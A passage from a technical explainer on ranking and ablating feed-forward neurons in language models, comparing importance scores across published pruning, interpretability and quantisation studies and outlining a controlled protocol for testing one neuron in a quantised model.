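| 6 | 0.998 | 0.498 | 0.015 |

The estimate is accurate when the activation, a, is 0.2. When a is 6, the estimate is about 34 times too small, because the probability of "yes" is already close to 1 and a slight change in the activation barely affects it. Measuring the gap between the final scores for "yes" and "no" removes the error in this example, because the gap has a gradient of 1 and falls by exactly a when the neuron is removed. In a real model, later layers can still make the gap a nonlinear function of the activation, and setting a large activation to zero is a bigger change. The approximation may therefore be least reliable for the neurons that an importance matrix ranks highest.

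### Five scores for one neuron

Researchers have ranked neurons by activation size, by the length of the neuron's column in ffn_down, by the product of the two, and by activation × gradient. A fifth score is the gain in log-probability,

$$\log p(t\mid h+a\,w)-\log p(t\mid h)$$

where t is the right token, h is the main vector before the neuron adds to it, and w is the neuron's column. It converts the main vector into token probabilities immediately, as if there were no later layers.

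These scores can all disagree. Suppose the right answer and its only rival start with equal final scores. Neurons A and C write to coordinates that nothing later uses. Neuron B adds 1 directly to the right answer's score. Neuron D adds 0.8 to a coordinate that a later layer doubles and then adds to the right answer's score. The last two columns measure the gap between the two answers' final scores.

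| Neuron | Activation size | Column length | Product | Log-probability gain | Activation × gradient | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Activation size and the product both rank A first, although removing A has no effect. Log-probability gain identifies B but misses D, which acts through a later layer. Activation × gradient exactly matches the effects of removal, but only because every step in this example is linear.

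### Experiments that zero ten neurons

Yu and Ananiadou (2023) made an early comparison of such scores in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. They kept 1,350 factual questions for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B, all with answers that were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. For each question, they zeroed the ten highest-ranked feed-forward neurons and ran the model again.

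Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, ran a similar test on GPT2-large, measuring how well it predicted the last token of ten hateful Wikipedia comments. The table shows the average probability of the correct token in both studies, and the average log-probability in the second.

| Ten neurons chosen by | GPT2-large, facts | Llama-7B, facts | GPT2-large, comments | Comments, log-probability |
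|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 7.1% | 21.5% | – | – |
| Column length | 7.1% | 21.3% | 98.7% | −0.01 |
| Activation size | 8.6% | 22.9% | 0.7% | −5.23 |
| Product | 8.1% | 22.6% | 39.6% | −1.14 |
| Log-probability gain | 3.4% | 9.2% | 10.0% | −10.88 |

On factual questions, removing the neurons with the largest activations slightly raised the average probability of the right answer. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that some of these neurons support competing tokens. Log-probability gain did best, but it has an advantage because its formula, unlike activation size, includes the right answer, and the test measures that answer's probability.

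On the hateful comments, activation size was far more effective. It even beat log-probability gain when measured by average probability, though not by average log-probability. The results would differ in this way if removing the neurons chosen by log-probability gain cut the prediction's probability to almost zero for nine comments out of ten but left it unchanged for the tenth. The average probability would then be about 10%, while the nine near-zero probabilities would make the average log-probability very low.

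Both studies zeroed ten neurons in GPT2-large, yet their results for activation size differed sharply. The difference may come from the token at which the researchers measured the activations. At the first token of a text, the largest activations may belong to neurons that create massive activations, which many models need. At the last token, they may belong to neurons with a much narrower role.

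Kavuri and colleagues also proposed their own score. They averaged the model's last-layer vectors over 2,000 hateful comments, fed the average back in as if it were a token, and ranked neurons by how much zeroing each one changed the probabilities of a list of hateful words. Removing the top ten neurons cut the average probability of the correct token to about 0.0005%, which is below the 0.002% expected from picking at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. This looks like general breakdown, similar to the effect of removing a super weight. Showing that the ten neurons have anything particular to do with hate speech would require a test on ordinary text.

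Their experiment on gender has a better control. They looked for neurons linked to male and female stereotypes, and tested whether GPT2-large still gave the right gender for people described in short biographies when these neurons were zeroed. Zeroing one "female" neuron, out of 184,320 neurons in the model, reduced accuracy for women from 95% to 14%, while accuracy for men hardly changed. But with eleven such neurons removed, accuracy was 97% for men and 3% for women, so the model was giving the male answer almost every time. The neurons may simply raise the probability of feminine words, whether or not the model has inferred the person's gender.

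Log-probability gain misses neurons like D in the invented example, so Yu and Ananiadou searched separately for neurons in earlier layers that activate the ones producing the answer. Zeroing 1,000 of these lowered the probability of the right answer by 95% in both models, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random neurons.

### Experiments that remove half the neurons

Activation size works much better for finding neurons that a model can do without. Sattarifard, Lavasani and colleagues (2025), in *GLASS*, removed half the neurons in every feed-forward layer to make models run faster on phones. An existing method, GRIFFIN, keeps the neurons that were most active on the user's prompt. *GLASS* averages each neuron's rank on the prompt with its rank on a larger sample of text, where neurons are scored by either activation size or the absolute value of activation × gradient.

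The reduced models were tested on 3,602 instructions that call for long answers. The table gives their perplexity on the full model's answers.

| Model | Prompt only | With activation size | With activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3.70 | 3.56 | 3.40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.25 | 4.04 | 4.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.01 | 4.48 | 4.49 |
| Phi 3 14B | 3.90 | 4.14 | 3.74 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 23.2 | 12.7 | 14.4 |

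Activation × gradient gave lower perplexity than activation size in seven of ten models. One of these results is doubtful because the paper prints the same activation-size perplexity, 5.5823, for two Qwen models. Most of the differences are small, and for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B they are within the printed uncertainty. Activation size did clearly better on both Gemma 3n models, which are trained to work with some neurons missing. Since both versions also use activations on the prompt, the comparison probably understates how much the two scores differ.

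The choice of text mattered more than the choice of score. Sattarifard and colleagues compared WikiText with text that each model had written itself, starting from an empty prompt. For Gemma 7B, switching from WikiText to the model's own text lowered KL divergence from 0.702 to 0.600 with activation size as the score. Switching from activation size to activation × gradient then lowered it only to 0.566. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. The test also used answers written by the models, which may have favoured the self-written sample.

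Activation size can succeed here because the neurons in the bottom half of a layer have small activations, which usually add little to the main vector, whatever the prompt. It can fail with ten neurons because a neuron at the top of the ranking can add a lot to that vector without affecting the token under test.

In the test by Kemme and colleagues, activation size × column length had an early lead over activation size, but the weights may not explain all of it. Their activation size measures only the gate value, while the product uses the neuron's full activation. They also used Shakespeare's plays for both calibration and measuring perplexity. After further training, at three-quarters width, the version using the product for neurons and attention heads answered 4.8% of TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 3.1% for the activation-size version and 3.7% for a model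 with its components in their original order. On the science questions in ARC-Easy, all three scored within about a point of one another.

Retraining can make up for an imperfect choice of which components to remove. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) used only activations to decide which neurons, attention heads and main-vector coordinates to cut from a 15-billion-parameter Nvidia model. They had ruled out gradients because of the memory and computation required. After retraining on 94 billion tokens, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.8 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 66.6 for the original. An earlier Nvidia model of similar size, trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens, scored 54.7. Activation size was good enough for this purpose, but the result doesn't show how well gradients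 would have worked with the same retraining.

### When removing a component misleads

A neuron can matter even if removing it has no effect, because another neuron may have the same effect on the output. Suppose two neurons detect the same thing, each with an activation of 1, and a later layer adds their activations but caps the sum at 1. Removing either neuron leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Activation × gradient is also zero for each neuron, because the sum of 2 is above the cap, so a small change in either activation doesn't change the output.

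Real models compensate in similar ways. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might teach a model to compensate. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), found the same when they removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

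Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to the final normalisation, which rescales what remains after an ablation. For example, if the main vector is (3, 4), root mean square normalisation turns the first coordinate into 0.85. If an ablation removes the second coordinate, leaving (3, 0), the first becomes 1.41, an increase of two thirds, even though no later component has changed its output.

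An ablation can also exaggerate a neuron's importance by giving later layers a value they never normally receive. This happens when zero replaces an activation that is always near 10, or when the mean, which might be 5, replaces one that is always either 0 or 10. Resampling avoids both problems for a single neuron, but it can still create an odd combination of activations, such as a neuron for French being active in the middle of an English sentence.

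The result also depends on the task. Yamamoto and colleagues masked 7,340 neurons in Qwen3-14B that they had linked to cultural knowledge. Accuracy fell from 66.0% to 35.8% on questions about everyday life in different countries, but rose from 71.3% to 76.2% on a test of whether a sentence answers a question.

### Using gradients to choose which weights to protect

Causal evidence can also guide quantisation directly. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, keep about 0.35% of a model's weights at 16 bits and quantise the others with GPTQ. They choose the weights to keep by the score

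$$|W|\cdot\Big|\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}\Big|\cdot|\hat W-W|$$

where L is the loss on the calibration text and Ŵ is the rounded weight. The last two factors come from the gradient estimate for patching. Where patching replaces an activation with its value from another prompt, this score replaces a weight with its rounded value. The product of the gradient and the rounding error has the same form as the estimate that Li and colleagues use in *ScaleBITS*.

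Xiao and colleagues justify the first factor, |W|, as a correction for weights that lie near a value on the rounding grid. These weights have a rounding error near zero, so the other two factors give them a low score even if they are important to the model. But multiplying by |W| cannot raise a score of zero, and a weight that rounding leaves unchanged needs little protection. In practice, the factor prioritises large weights.

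The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at about 2 bits per weight. GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems. Guessing would give 25% on MMLU. Each method used examples of the task for calibration.

| Method | Bits per weight | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16 | 73.5 | 66.5 |
| GPTQ | 2.00 | 2.9 | 26.8 |
| SPQR | 2.14 | 1.2 | 25.9 |
| SqueezeLLM | 2.15 | 2.1 | 26.3 |
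| SliM-LLM | 2.125 | 20.1 | 34.8 |
| Task-Circuit Quantization | 2.10 | 36.1 | 49.2 |

SliM-LLM, which uses weights and activations to set precision, came second. None of the methods ranks weights by activation size alone, but SliM-LLM's score comes closest to doing so. Task-Circuit Quantization beat SliM-LLM by 16 points on GSM8K and 14 on MMLU, though its quantised model was still much worse than the original.

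Part of the lead depends on calibrating with text that matches the task. On MMLU's humanities questions, the lead was 12.7 points with humanities examples as calibration text and 7.2 points with general text. The lead is also smaller at higher precision. At 3.1 bits, Task-Circuit Quantization scored about 64 on MMLU, 96% of the original model's score, while SliM-LLM scored 62.0.

These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that gradients from the original model gave no meaningful ranking of layers, because the score Xiao and colleagues use in *Task-Circuit Quantization* is also based on the gradient at the original weights. But Li and colleagues were predicting the change in loss for a whole layer, where positive and negative terms can cancel. Xiao and colleagues take the absolute value for every weight and only need to find the few highest. A gradient can be good enough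 for that and still be useless for predicting the total change in loss.

### Controls and held-out questions

Yamamoto and colleagues' experiment is a useful example of how to test a candidate, because they compared the selected neurons with random ones and tested them on new material. They ranked neurons by activation × gradient on questions about food, work and sport in 16 countries. They then subtracted each neuron's score on the same answer options without the question, to remove neurons that only help with the format. They also discarded neurons that responded strongly to country names in a simple reading exercise.

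They then masked the selected neurons and asked the model questions about education, family and holidays. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen neurons, repeating this with ten different draws. The table gives accuracy on these questions and on the CommonsenseQA benchmark.

| Model | Culture, original | Culture, selected masked | Culture, random masked | Common sense, original | Common sense, selected masked | Common sense, random masked |
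|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.0 | 35.8 | 65.5 | 81.8 | 75.2 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 | 32.2 | 57.8 | 76.7 | 52.0 | 72.8 |

In Gemma and Qwen, the damage is fairly specific to culture. In Llama, accuracy fell by 28 points on culture and 25 on common sense, which means that many of the selected neurons must have a more general function. CommonsenseQA contains some cultural questions, but they are unlikely to explain a 25-point fall. The three models would have looked similar on the culture test alone.

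Yamamoto and colleagues also tried CAPE, an older method that selects neurons by how often their activations are positive on texts about different cultures. Masking the neurons it selected hardly affected Gemma's scores. Yamamoto and colleagues could not reproduce CAPE's published results, so the small effect may reflect a difference in implementation as well as a weakness of the method.

### Testing a candidate from an importance matrix

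Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the highest-scoring channel of ffn_down in layer 30 of Llama-2-13B-chat matters for answering factual questions. The channel's position in the importance-matrix file gives its number. Because the tensor is ffn_down, removing the channel removes a single neuron. Removing a channel of attn_q would affect much more of the model, because that channel is a coordinate of the main vector, which many components share.

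1. Fix the output measure before running anything. A suitable one is the gap between the final scores of the right answer and the best wrong one, averaged over 500 questions. KL divergence on ordinary text can serve as a second measure, to detect general damage.
2. Choose 50 control neurons from the same layer. They should match the candidate as closely as possible in activation size × column length, so that removing any of them moves the main vector about as far. If no neuron comes close, subtract a vector of the same length in a random direction instead.
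3. Set the candidate to its mean, then repeat with zero and with values from other texts. Do the same for each control. Removing the candidate together with the neurons whose activations correlate most with it can reveal a backup.
4. Use questions and texts that played no part in making the importance matrix or choosing the candidate. Include a task that the neuron should not affect.
5. Repeat the experiment in the quantised model, with averages measured in that model. Quantisation doesn't reorder neurons, so the channel number stays the same.

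In a hypothetical test, mean ablation of the candidate narrows the gap by 0.30, while the controls change it by between −0.05 and 0.08. If the candidate were no different from the controls, it would have a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of narrowing the gap the most. An engineer who tests ten unremarkable candidates has an 18% chance of seeing at least one do so, so a surprising result needs to be checked on a second set of questions. If the controls had instead narrowed the gap by 0.20 to 0.40, the candidate's effect would be typical of any neuron that size.

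Zero ablation in the original model can be done by setting the neuron's column in ffn_down to zero. A column is harder to edit in a quantised GGUF file because each of its weights shares a block with weights from other columns. The neuron's row in ffn_up is easier to edit because it occupies whole blocks of its own. Setting the scales and any minimums in those blocks to zero makes the up value zero, which makes the neuron's activation zero too.

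Sensitivity to rounding needs a separate test. The engineer can convert the quantised ffn_down tensor back to ordinary numbers, copy only the candidate neuron's column into the 16-bit model, and measure the same gap again. If removing the neuron narrows the gap by 0.30 but substituting the rounded column narrows it by only 0.002, the neuron matters for the task but its column needs no extra bits.
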